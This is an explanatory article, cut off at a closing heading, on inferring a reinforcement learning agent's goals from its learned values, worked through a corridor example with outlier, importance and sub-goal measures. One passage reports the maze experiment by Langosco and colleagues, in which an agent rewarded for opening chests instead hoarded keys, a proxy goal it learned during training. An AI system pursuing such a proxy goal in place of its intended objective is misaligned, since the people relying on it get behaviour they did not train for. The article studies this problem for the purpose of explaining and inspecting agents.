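# Reading an agent's goals from its learned action values

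## What is an action-value function, and why might it show what an agent wants?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that gives it numerical rewards. Game-playing programs and robot controllers often learn this way. Many of these agents learn an *action-value function*, a table or neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each action available in each situation. The agent uses these estimates to choose its actions. Someone studying the agent can also read them, and might hope to learn what the agent is trying to achieve.

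Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed reading an agent's goals in this way. They hold that learned values show which situations matter to an agent, and so its goals and sub-goals, and they look for these among the values unusually far from the average. They proposed this because people who hand a critical task to a trained agent need to know what it can and cannot do, but training produces a rule for acting without an explanation of that rule. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers in the field and places Sequeira and Gervasio among those who summarise an agent's behaviour by showing people short, informative stretches of it.

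### States, rewards and returns

At each step the environment is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can always choose the same action in a given state, such as going left, or it can assign probabilities to several actions.

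In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3. Cell 1 contains a key, which the agent picks up on entering. A locked door stands between cells 4 and 5, and the agent can pass only if it has the key. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). The agent can move left or right, and in cell 4 it can also step into a pit, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. All other moves give a reward of 0, and moving into an end wall or the locked door leaves the agent where it is.

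A state in the corridor consists of a cell and whether the agent holds the key. Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, requires a state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The key makes a difference because an agent in cell 4 is one step from the prize if it holds the key, but otherwise must walk back to cell 1 and return. The agent has a choice to make in seven states: cells 2, 3 and 4 without the key, and cells 1 to 4 with it.

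What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. In the corridor, γ is 0.9, so a prize of 10 counts for 10 if it comes on the next move, 9 if it comes one move later, and 8.1 if it comes a move after that. If γ were 0, only the next reward would matter to the agent. If γ were 1, an agent that wandered for a hundred moves before opening the door would earn the same return as one that went straight there.

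### State values, action values and the Bellman equation

The *state value* V(s) is the return expected from state s when the agent follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the return expected when the agent first takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better it is to take action a first than to follow the policy from the start. "Expected" here means averaged over chance outcomes.

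These numbers depend on the policy as well as the environment. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a grid of 25 squares, again with γ at 0.9, where any move out of one special square gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge. If the agent moves at random, the special square has a value of 8.8, which is less than the reward of 10 because the agent then tends to bump into the edge and lose points. Under the best policy, the square has a value of 24.4 because the agent goes straight back and collects the 10 again every five moves.

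Values of neighbouring states also constrain one another. The return from now on is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. An action's value must therefore equal its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and this rule is the *Bellman equation*. For an agent that always acts in the best possible way, it takes the form

Q\*(s,a) = E[ r + γ maxᵦ Q\*(s′,b) ]

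where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and b ranges over the actions available there. E stands for the expectation and the asterisk for the optimal policy. The optimal state value V\*(s) is the highest of the action values in s.

We can solve the equation for the corridor by working backwards from the prize. An agent in cell 4 with the key steps through the door, receives 10 and ends the episode, so cell 4 with the key is worth 10.00. Cell 3 is one move further away, so it is worth 0.9 × 10.00 = 9.00. Cells 2 and 1 are worth 8.10 and 7.29. An agent in cell 2 without the key can step left into cell 1 and get the key, reaching a state worth 7.29, so cell 2 without the key is worth 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. Discounting again for each further cell gives 5.90 for cell 3 and 5.31 for cell 4. As a check, the shortest route from the start takes six moves, and 10 discounted five times is 5.90.

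The optimal action values for all seven states are as follows.

| State | Left | Right | Pit | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, no key | 6.56 | 5.31 | – | 6.56 |
| Cell 3, no key | 5.90 | 4.78 | – | 5.90 |
| Cell 4, no key | 5.31 | 4.78 | −10.00 | 5.31 |
| Cell 1, key | 6.56 | 7.29 | – | 7.29 |
| Cell 2, key | 6.56 | 8.10 | – | 8.10 |
| Cell 3, key | 7.29 | 9.00 | – | 9.00 |
| Cell 4, key | 8.10 | 10.00 | −10.00 | 10.00 |

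At the start, going left has an advantage of 0 because it is what the optimal policy does. Going right has an advantage of −1.12 because the agent loses two moves, one out and one back. Stepping into the pit has an advantage of −15.31 without the key and −20.00 with it. The penalty for the pit is 10 either way, but an agent with the key has more future reward to lose.

### Learning the values from experience

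Working out that table took a full knowledge of the corridor. An agent usually starts with none. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, arrives at the same numbers by experience. The agent keeps an estimate for every state and action, and after each move it corrects one of them:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the value estimated from the latest move and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of this difference the agent corrects. After each observed move, the correction pushes the estimates towards agreement with the Bellman equation.

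Suppose that every estimate starts at 0, that α is 0.5, and that the agent takes the shortest route on every run. The first run changes only the value of stepping through the door, which rises from 0 to 5. Every earlier move led to a state whose estimates were still 0, so the values of those moves stayed at 0. On the second run, the value of the door step rises to 7.5, and the value of moving from cell 3 to cell 4 with the key rises from 0 to 2.25. Each later run gives a positive value to one more move, going back along the route from the door. The value of the first move rises above 0 only on the sixth run, when it reaches 0.09. Its correct value is 5.90.

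*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that the agent's estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 under certain conditions. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must store a separate entry for each pair of state and action. It must also try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). Watkins and Dayan warn that early in learning, the values may not accurately reflect even the policy those values define.

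So Q can refer to either the true action-value function, which is a mathematical fact about an environment and a policy, or the learned one, which is a set of numbers stored in the agent. An observer who inspects the agent will find only the learned one. In a corridor with seven states, the two can agree to many decimal places. But backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, by Sutton and Barto's count, and no agent can store a table of that size or visit every entry. For large problems, designers instead train a neural network to approximate the values, as in the deep Q-network (DQN). The convergence proof assumes a look-up table and does not extend to such networks.

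Agents also differ in how they use their learned values. A trained Q-learner is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the action with the highest value in its current state, so anyone reading its action values is reading the values that determine its actions. (During training it also tries other actions to explore.) Other agents have two learned parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates values, usually V rather than Q. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, but the trained actor can run without the critic. The two parts can also disagree, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found in a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

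### Why values look like a record of goals

A list of the rewards an agent can receive is easy to obtain but is often a poor guide to how the agent will behave. In the corridor, picking up the key gives a reward of 0, the same as walking into a wall. Sequeira and Gervasio note more generally that when reward is delayed, important actions may carry no positive reward. Designers often intend this. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. The reward function of a program rewarded only for winning contains nothing the program learns about the value of a rook or of the centre of the board.

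The agent's action values reflect rewards it has yet to reach. The move into cell 1 earns no reward, yet it has an action value of 6.56, while turning back from cell 2 has 5.31. Having the key raises the value of cell 2 from 6.56 to 8.10. Sutton and Barto describe optimal values as making the long-term return "locally and immediately available", so the agent does not have to look ahead. An observer can likewise use a single number to see what the agent has learned to expect from that point on.

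The other attraction of action values is that, as Sequeira and Gervasio note, the agent learns them itself, while the designer sets the reward from outside. A Q-learner in the corridor that has fallen into the pit several times but never got through the door has the same reward function as an expert. If its value table started at zero, the table now has negative numbers at the pit and zeros everywhere else. A reader could tell from the table, but not from the reward function, that this agent has learned of something to avoid and nothing to seek.

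### Three things called a goal

An agent's "goal" may mean its training reward, its behavioural objective, or whatever its learned values rank highest. People who infer goals from values can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

The *training reward* is the reward the agent was trained on. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that all we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. On that usage, from its first move the corridor agent has the goal of reaching cell 5, before it has learned anything, and we can know this without inspecting its action values.

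The *behavioural objective* is the reward that an agent's behaviour appears to maximise. The term comes from Langosco and colleagues, who built environments in which this objective differs from the training reward. In one, an agent moves through a maze that holds keys and chests. It earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. They trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This had been a good way to earn reward during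 training, and the agent may have learned it because keys offered more frequent successes than chests did.

Langosco and colleagues make "appears to maximise" exact by assigning each candidate reward function a prior probability and weighting it by how probable that reward would make the agent's path. They did this for a small gridworld where each candidate rewarded one square, but they acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Their definition doesn't use the agent's action values. Similarly, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes policies that behave "as if" they were pursuing a proxy goal, one that was only correlated with the intended goal during training.

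Which action and state have the highest learned values is a fact about the inside of the agent. In the table for the corridor, the highest-valued action is the step to the right from cell 4 with the key, at 10.00, and the highest-valued state is cell 4 with the key. Cell 5, where the prize is, has no row because the episode ends there, and a state from which no reward can follow has a value of 0.

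For a corridor agent with correct values, the three senses agree closely. The agent is rewarded for entering cell 5, it goes there, and its highest action value is for the move that enters that cell. The maze agent was rewarded for chests but behaved as though it were after keys. Its behaviour alone does not show whether its learned values ranked chests or keys higher.

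## How does the outlier test find states an agent values or avoids?

The corridor agent has only sixteen action values, so a person can easily read them all. An agent in a larger environment may have many thousands, most of them unremarkable. To find the few worth examining, Sequeira and Gervasio search for *value outliers*, state-action pairs whose learned value is unusually far from the average.

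### The rule

The search needs little data beyond the action values a Q-learner already stores. The agent also counts how often it has visited each state, how often it has taken each action there, and how often each next state followed. It uses these counts to estimate how likely each outcome is. For each state-action pair, it keeps running averages of the reward and of the prediction error, which is the difference in brackets in the Q-learning update.

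Sequeira and Gervasio analyse these data at three levels. The lowest concerns the task, such as which actions bring unusual rewards or have unpredictable results. The middle level concerns how the agent interacts with its environment, including how often it meets a situation, how consistently it acts there and what values it has learned. The top level combines results from the other two. Value outliers belong to the middle level, and Sequeira and Gervasio describe them in an appendix, among the analyses they did not show to participants in their user study. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* (Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio, 2019) presented an earlier version of the framework, with the same three levels and the same aim of showing an agent's learned preferences and goals.

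A pair (s,a) is a value outlier if

|Q(s,a) − Q̄| > λσ

where Q̄ is the mean of the action values and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean. The number λ (lambda) sets how many standard deviations away a value must be. Dividing a value's distance from the mean by σ gives its *z-score*, so the rule flags every pair with a z-score above λ or below −λ. Sequeira and Gervasio write the formula out for rewards and then apply it to action values. They call λ an arbitrary threshold and give no method for choosing it. In their own experiments they set it to 2 for values and 2.5 for rewards.

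They take high outliers to be situations "conducive for the agent to attain its goals", and low outliers to be situations that might keep it from completing its task. Where a state consists of several features, they also apply the rule to single features to find out which objects the agent values. Calling a situation conducive to a goal is a weaker claim than calling it a goal. But the same passage introduces the analysis as a way to find situations that denote the agent's goals and sub-goals, so a reader could easily mistake every high outlier for a goal or sub-goal.

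The word "outlier" can also mislead. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993), a guide for quality-control engineers, quotes a common definition of an outlier as an observation so far from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. If the action values are correct, that suspicion is always wrong, because the same Bellman equation determines every entry in the table, including the extreme ones. The book also distinguishes formal tests, which a statistician needs before discarding data, from looser labelling rules, which pick out observations to investigate. The value-outlier rule makes most sense as a labelling rule.

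### The test in the corridor

The sixteen action values in the corridor have a mean of 4.72 and a standard deviation of 5.74. With λ set to 2, the rule flags any value below −6.77 or above 16.21. It flags both moves into the pit, which have a value of −10.00 and a z-score of −2.56. It does not flag the step through the door to the prize, which has the highest value in the table, 10.00, but a z-score of only 0.92.

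In the corridor, the rule finds what the agent avoids but misses what it seeks. No return there can exceed 10, so none can reach the upper limit of 16.21.

Lowering λ to 0.9 would flag only the two pit moves and the step through the door, which are the moves a person would pick out by hand. But nobody would choose 0.9 without already knowing which moves it should flag, because more than a third of the values in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lie at least 0.9 standard deviations from the mean.

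### Why the prize does not stand out

The prize raises the value of every move on the way to it, from 5.90 for the first move to 10.00 for the step through the door. Even moves in the wrong direction keep most of this value, because they add only two moves to the route. Discounting therefore spreads the value of a goal over all the states from which the agent can reach it, and the goal's own entry is only slightly higher than the neighbouring entries.

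The pit has no such effect on the values around it, because the Bellman equation for an optimal agent passes back only the value of the best action in the next state, and stepping into the pit is never the best action. Its −10 stays in two entries, and no other entry is close to it in value. If the agent sometimes fell into the pit by chance, the pit would also lower the values of the states before it. For an agent that chooses well, an avoidable danger therefore tends to stand out from the rest of the table in a way that a reachable goal does not.

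A bigger prize doesn't solve the problem, because it raises all the values leading up to the prize in the same proportion. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 10, the z-score of the step through the door would rise from 0.92 to 1.50, and no prize could raise it above 1.51.

A discount factor closer to 1 makes the spreading worse. At γ = 0.99, delay barely reduces the values, so all values except those of the pit moves lie between 9.32 and 10.00, and the z-score of the step through the door falls to 0.44.

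High outliers do appear when most of the agent's states are far from any reward. Suppose the agent has to walk 100 moves in a straight line to a prize of 10, again with γ at 0.9, and we count only the forward move in each state. Most of these values are close to 0. Their mean is 1.00 and their standard deviation is 2.06, so the rule with λ at 2 flags everything above 5.13, which includes the final move and the six moves before it. An observer who took each flagged pair for a goal would count seven goals instead of one. Sequeira and Gervasio's more cautious word, "conducive", fits this case well.

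### What the result depends on

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales the values, their mean and their standard deviation by that number, so the z-scores stay the same. This makes it easier to compare agents whose designers used different units, but it also means that z-scores don't show how large the rewards are. For example, a corridor with a prize of 0.001 and a pit of −0.001 gives exactly the same outliers as the original corridor.

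Extreme entries inflate the standard deviation, which can keep the test from flagging other entries, or even one another. Filling in the pit would change no other value in the corridor, because the optimal policy never enters the pit. But the standard deviation of the remaining fourteen values would fall from 5.74 to 1.52, and the step through the door would have a z-score of 2.08, high enough for the rule to flag it. So whether the prize counts as an outlier depends on whether there is a pit, even though the agent's route and expected return are the same either way.

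The two pit moves also hide each other. Suppose that the pit opened only for an agent holding the key, leaving one pit move among fifteen entries. Its z-score would be −3.53, enough for a threshold of 3. With two pit moves, each has a z-score of −2.56, and neither passes. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, proved that this limit holds however extreme the outliers are. Among n values of which k are outliers, no z-score can exceed

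√[(n − 1)(n − k) / (nk)]

For two equal outliers among sixteen values, the largest possible z-score is 2.56. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation, as in the figures above, raises it to 2.65. With λ at 3, the rule therefore could not flag the two pit moves, even if the penalty were a million. Chamness and Traylor found the same kind of limit in data on computer disks arranged in groups of fourteen. The z-scores of disk usage never exceeded 3.474, which is the largest z-score that one disk in fourteen can have. The team that supplied the data had attributed the limit to physical constraints.

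In large tables, by contrast, the test flags many pairs by chance. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that a single draw from a normal distribution has about a 0.1% chance of lying three or more standard deviations above the mean, but that the largest of 100 draws has a 12.6% chance. At λ = 2, about one in 22 normally distributed values lies above the upper limit or below the lower one. In a table of ten thousand such action values, the rule should flag several hundred pairs, even if nothing about the agent's task sets those pairs apart.

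Action values need not follow a normal distribution. In the corridor they bunch between 4.78 and 10.00, with a long tail below, and in the 100-move walk they bunch near 0, with a long tail above. The rule sets its limits at equal distances on either side of the mean, so with a skewed distribution it tends to find outliers only in the long tail. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that skewed data often appear to contain outliers if one wrongly assumes that the distribution is normal. Because of this skew, someone using the rule to read an agent's goals may find only dangers in one environment and only approaches to a reward in another.

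The result also depends on which pairs go into the mean. For rewards, Sequeira and Gervasio use the average reward that the agent collected, so frequent rewards count more than rare ones. They do not say whether the mean action value should likewise give more weight to actions the agent takes often. In the corridor, an expert agent takes the same six moves on every run, and the values of those moves have a mean of 7.81 and a standard deviation of 1.40. Measured against these figures, the pit moves lie more than twelve standard deviations below the mean. But two harmless moves, going right from cell 3 without the key and bumping into the locked door, also fall below the limit, with z-scores of −2.16. These moves only delay the agent. If the observer leaves out every pair that the expert never uses, the rule flags nothing.

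Pairs that the agent has never tried are also a problem, because their entries still hold the designer's initial value. In two of the three agents that Sequeira and Gervasio trained, that value was 5,000, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. An observer can use the visit counts to exclude such entries. Sequeira and Gervasio let the user choose whether to collect the data during training, which preserves a record of what the agent found difficult, or afterwards, which better represents its final policy.

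### Using the median instead

When outliers inflate the standard deviation, a standard way to handle them is to replace the mean with the median (the middle value in sorted order) and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median distance from the median. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for normally distributed data. A single extreme value can move the mean by any amount, but *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) explains that the median can tolerate anomalies in up to half of the data.

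The sixteen corridor values have a median of 6.56 and a scaled MAD of 2.06. The table compares the two methods' z-scores.

| Values counted | Method | Moves into the pit | Step through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | Mean and standard deviation | −2.56 | 0.92 |
| All 16 | Median and MAD | −8.02 | 1.67 |
| 14, without the pit | Mean and standard deviation | – | 2.08 |
| 14, without the pit | Median and MAD | – | 1.86 |

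With the median, the pit moves no longer keep each other from being flagged. Their scores would exceed even the stricter threshold of 3.5 that *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) used to find anomalous human ratings of translations and summaries. The score for the step through the door also depends much less on whether there is a pit. But at λ = 2, this method does not flag the step with or without a pit. The median makes the test less sensitive to extreme values, but discounting still puts the values of ordinary moves close to the value of the last move.

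*An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) cautions that scaling the MAD by the usual factor of 1.4826 can lead to wrong results when the distribution is not normal or not symmetrical. The corridor's distribution is neither normal nor symmetrical. Also, if more than half of the entries in a table are equal, the MAD is zero and the z-score is undefined. That could easily happen in a table full of actions the agent has never tried.

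### Comparing actions within a state

A different approach is to compare each action only with the other actions in the same state. Whatever value they all share, such as being close to the prize, then cancels out. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the *importance* of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

The measure of a state's importance comes from earlier work on agents that teach other agents by Torrey and Taylor, who used it to choose when to give advice. A state is important if a wrong choice there would greatly reduce the agent's future reward. For example, a driver who takes a wrong turning in a city may lose very little time, because the next turning leads to the same place, while missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay.

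Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) had a similar idea in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They call a state *critical* if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting optimally. In their formal definition, the best action value must exceed the *average* action value in that state by more than some threshold t:

maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions. The corridor gives the following figures. The last column shows what state importance would be if there were no pit.

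| State | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus worst, no pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, no key | 1.25 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| Cell 3, no key | 1.12 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Cell 4, no key | 15.31 | 5.28 | 0.53 |
| Cell 1, key | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Cell 2, key | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Cell 3, key | 1.71 | 0.86 | 1.71 |
| Cell 4, key | 20.00 | 7.30 | 1.90 |

Both measures rank cell 4 with the key first and cell 4 without it second, because of the pit. If the pit were removed, cell 4 without the key would drop from second place to last. The agent can reach the prize in one move from cell 4 with the key, so that state would stay first, but only by a small margin. An observer can't tell from a state's score whether its best action is unusually good or its worst unusually bad, and has to look at the separate action values. Cell 2 without the key, where moving right fetches the key, scores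 lower than cell 3 with the key, where the agent is only walking towards the door.

HIGHLIGHTS, the program Amir and Amir built around this measure, runs the agent in simulation and computes importance only for the states it visits. It saves the most important ones, with the steps just before and after, as short clips for people to watch. In their experiments with a version of Pac-Man, each summary had five clips of 40 steps. A trained corridor agent starts in cell 3 and goes straight for the key, so it never enters cell 4 without it. Of the states it visits, the two most important are cell 4 with the key, at 20.00, and cell 3 with the key, at 1.71.

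Amir and Amir point out that the measure may make little sense when a state offers many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst of them. The worst action has less influence when the best is compared with the average instead. If cell 4 with the key offered 97 more actions, each worth 9.00, its importance would still be 20.00, but the difference between best and average would fall from 7.30 to 1.19. Amir and Amir also note that a poorly trained agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important, since the measure relies on the agent's own values.

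Huang and colleagues also define critical states without using action values. Under this second definition, a state is critical if the policy's *entropy* there, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the available actions, is below a threshold. This definition is useless for a greedy agent, which always takes the same action in a given state and so has zero entropy everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a method that rewards randomness as well as success, so that an agent learns to act at random where its choice makes little difference. They still found the definition based on action values more reliable, because an agent can sometimes exploit quirks of its environment to look random without any real effect on what it does.

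### From tables to neural networks

All the calculations so far use a list of states. An agent whose input is camera images or a game screen has no such list. It rarely receives exactly the same image twice, so counting visits to a state is pointless, and its action values come from a neural network that produces a number for any input. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) acknowledge in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier system worked only for agents with tables.

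The toolkit that Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) describe in *IXDRL* analyses moments in the agent's runs instead of entries in a table. They let a trained agent act in its environment, 1,000 times in each of their experiments, and record what its networks produce at every step. They then compute several measures for each step, generally on a scale from −1 to 1. The one they call *value* is the state value, rescaled so that the lowest found at any step of any run becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

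value(t) = 2 × (V(sₜ) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min) − 1

A value near 1 is taken as a sign that the agent is near its goals, and a low value as a sign that it is far from them. On the corridor agent's shortest route, the six states before the prize would have values of −1, −0.68, −0.32, 0.07, 0.51 and 1.

Unlike the outlier rule, this scale puts the state next to the prize at the top. But it always puts some state at the top and another at the bottom, even if they differ little. The corridor's starting position scores −1, although the agent expects a return of 5.90 from there and is in no danger. The pit gets no score, because the measure covers only states that the agent visits, and a trained agent never steps in. The toolkit has a separate measure for finding dangers, *riskiness*. For agents with action values, riskiness is the difference in value between the best and worst actions, which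 Amir and Amir call importance. For agents that learn a policy directly, Sequeira and Gervasio instead use the difference in probability between the two most likely actions.

They still look for unusual moments, but now use the interquartile range instead of standard deviations. This is the distance between the value a quarter of the way up the ordered list and the value three quarters of the way up. In the usual form of this method, an outlier lies more than 1.5 times that distance below the lower value or above the upper one. In the original corridor table, this rule would flag values below 1.08 or above 11.66, so it would again pick out the two pit moves but not the step through the door.

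The toolkit also measures how the value changes over time, which the outlier rule ignores. *Goal conduciveness* is the slope of the rescaled state value, and Sequeira and Gervasio describe it as how fast the agent is moving towards or away from its goal. They estimate the slope from the values at the latest few steps, multiply it by 100 to make small changes visible, and then compress the result so that it lies between −1 and 1:

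goal conduciveness = x / √(1 + x²), where x = 100 × slope

The paper's formula uses the sine of an angle, which is equivalent. If the value rises by 1% of its full range in one step, goal conduciveness is 0.71, and at 5% it is 0.98. In a corridor with only six moves, every step towards the prize scores above 0.99, so the measure shows the direction of change but little about its size. It can distinguish between sizes of change better when episodes last hundreds or thousands of steps.

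Sequeira and Gervasio are particularly interested in falling values and in sudden large changes, which may mean that something unexpected has happened. But a state's value covers only rewards still to come, so it also often drops just after the agent has collected one. In Sutton and Barto's grid, the agent earns 10 points by leaving a special square with a value of 24.4 and lands on a square with a value of 16.0. Goal conduciveness would be strongly negative at that step, although the agent has just earned the largest reward available.

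## Can values reveal sub-goals as well as final goals?

A sub-goal is something an agent seeks because it leads to something else. The key in the corridor is one example, since taking it earns no reward but the agent cannot open the door without it. To find sub-goals, Sequeira and Gervasio compare each state's value with the values of the states that directly follow it, whereas the outlier test compares it with an overall average.

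### Local maxima and minima

The comparison uses the state value V(s) and the agent's record of which states have followed which. Let T(s) be the set of states that the agent has observed to follow s, whatever action it took. Then

s is a local maximum if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every s′ in T(s)

s is a local minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every s′ in T(s)

Unlike the outlier test, finding maxima and minima needs no threshold. Sequeira and Gervasio describe maxima as favourable situations or acquired preferences, and minima as highly adverse situations that the agent wants to avoid. In an appendix they go further and call the maxima "learned goals", and then sub-goals. They also caution that more experiments are needed to characterise all the situations where maxima and minima occur.

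The table applies the definitions to a corridor agent that has correct values and has tried every action. The end of an episode has a value of 0.

| State | Value | Values that can follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, no key | 6.56 | 7.29, 5.90 | Neither |
| Cell 3, no key | 5.90 | 6.56, 5.31 | Neither |
| Cell 4, no key | 5.31 | 5.90, 5.31 (locked door), 0 (pit) | Neither |
| Cell 1, key | 7.29 | 7.29 (wall), 8.10 | Minimum |
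| Cell 2, key | 8.10 | 7.29, 9.00 | Neither |
| Cell 3, key | 9.00 | 8.10, 10.00 | Neither |
| Cell 4, key | 10.00 | 9.00, 0 (door), 0 (pit) | Maximum |

The only maximum is cell 4 with the key, one step from the prize. This is an improvement on the outlier test, which missed the prize altogether. The only minimum is cell 1 with the key, the state the agent reaches by picking the key up. The agent has to go there on every run, and the state is worth more than any state without the key. It counts as a minimum only because the agent's next move takes it closer to the prize. Sequeira and Gervasio's interpretation would wrongly treat it as a situation the agent wants to avoid.

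The result also depends on what the agent has tried. If the record held only the expert's shortest route, each state on it would have a single successor. All five states before cell 4 with the key would then be minima, since each leads only to a better state. If the agent had never stepped into the pit from cell 4 without the key, that state would also be a minimum.

### Why the key does not show up

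The Bellman equation explains this result. When an optimal agent makes a move with a certain outcome and no reward, the value of its current state is γ times the value of the next one. Turned round, this gives

V(next) = V(now) / γ

Since γ is less than 1, a positive value rises at every such step. In the corridor it rises by about 11% per move, including the move that picks up the key, where the rise from 6.56 to 7.29 is proportionally the same as the rise from 8.10 to 9.00. The agent already expected to get the key, so getting it doesn't change the agent's prospects.

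If the move earns a reward r, then V(now) = r + γV(next), so

V(next) = (V(now) − r) / γ

The value falls only if the reward r is greater than (1 − γ)V(now). When γ is 0.9, r must exceed a tenth of the current value.

Much the same holds when outcomes depend on chance. At a local maximum, no state that follows is worth more than V(s), so the Bellman equation gives V(s) ≤ E[r] + γV(s), where E[r] is the expected immediate reward of the best action. Hence E[r] ≥ (1 − γ)V(s). If the values are correct and V(s) is positive, a state can be a local maximum only if the agent expects to be paid on its very next move. (Where V(s) is negative, because the agent expects more punishment than reward, a maximum needs no reward at all.)

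Rewarding the agent for picking up the key can create a local maximum in the values. If the reward is +3, cell 2 without the key is worth 3 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 9.56, which is more than its neighbours, cell 1 with the key (7.29) and cell 3 without it (8.60). The agent still takes the same six moves. The new maximum is in the state before the agent has the key, and the state in which it first holds the key is still a minimum. A reward of 0.5 would create no maximum, because the value falls when the agent picks up the key only if the reward exceeds 0.73.

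Now suppose the door is unlocked, so the key is useless, but the key still gives a reward of 3. Cell 2 without the key is worth 9.56, as before, and is still a maximum. An agent starting in cell 3 now heads straight for the prize, which is worth 9.00, rather than going back for the key first, which is worth 8.60. So the same maximum appears whether the agent needs the key and always fetches it or doesn't need it and ignores it. A maximum marks a place where the agent could collect a reward on its next move, but it doesn't show whether that reward, or the object that comes with it, leads to anything else.

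Sequeira and Gervasio's results fit this account. They trained agents to play Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river to reach lilypads. For their most successful agent, the maxima were situations where the frog stood on a log facing a lilypad, one jump from the reward. The minima included the starting position, where a new frog appears after a death but also after a success.

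A means can be easier to see in the values when getting it depends on chance. If the agent failed to grab the key half the time and stayed in cell 2, that cell would be worth only 5.96. Getting the key would then raise the value by 22% instead of 11%, because the agent could not have counted on it. Something similar may explain what Sequeira and Gervasio saw in a combat task built on the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The agent had to destroy an enemy building. If it captured another building on the way, it could sometimes gain aircraft, which the defenders could not shoot down. It valued situations highly only when it had the aircraft, and its prediction errors were large when they arrived. An observer could learn that the aircraft mattered to the agent's prospects, but neither a jump in value nor a high level afterwards makes a state a local maximum.

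### Paths from minima to maxima

A single state shows little about how an agent reaches its goals, so Sequeira and Gervasio also extract sequences of moves. They build a network of states linked by the observed transitions. A variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, then finds the most likely path from a chosen starting state to each possible end state. In their user study, the paths ran from a local minimum to a local maximum, to show the agent getting out of difficulty and reaching something it had learned to prefer.

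The probability of each step is the estimated probability that the agent chooses the action, multiplied by the estimated probability that the action leads to the next state. Sequeira and Gervasio's formula adds these step probabilities, but the probability of a whole path is their product, and a sum would favour longer paths. They choose the end state with the highest p × V, where p is the probability of the path to that state and V is the state's value.

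In the original corridor, the path runs from cell 1 with the key to cell 4 with the key. It starts just after the agent has picked up the key, so a viewer would see the agent walk to the door but not fetch the key. If cell 4 without the key also counts as a minimum, a second path starts there and includes the detour to fetch it. Sequeira and Gervasio show the longest sequence they find, which here would be the second, more informative path. A viewer could then work out that the agent needs the key, but from watching the detour rather than from any value attached to it.

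Adding a reward for the key can make this path end earlier. Suppose again that the reward for the key is 3 and the agent has taken its best action 90% of the time. From cell 4 without the key, the maximum in cell 2 is two moves away and scores 0.9² × 9.56 = 7.74. The maximum by the door is six moves away and scores 0.9⁶ × 10 = 5.31. The chosen path would therefore end in cell 2, one move before the agent takes the key.

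Users can also choose their own start and end states. A user who suspects the key matters could ask for the most likely path from the start to the door and check whether it goes through cell 1. This may be the most useful way to look for sub-goals with these tools, but the user has to guess the sub-goal first.

### Contradictory goals and contradictory values

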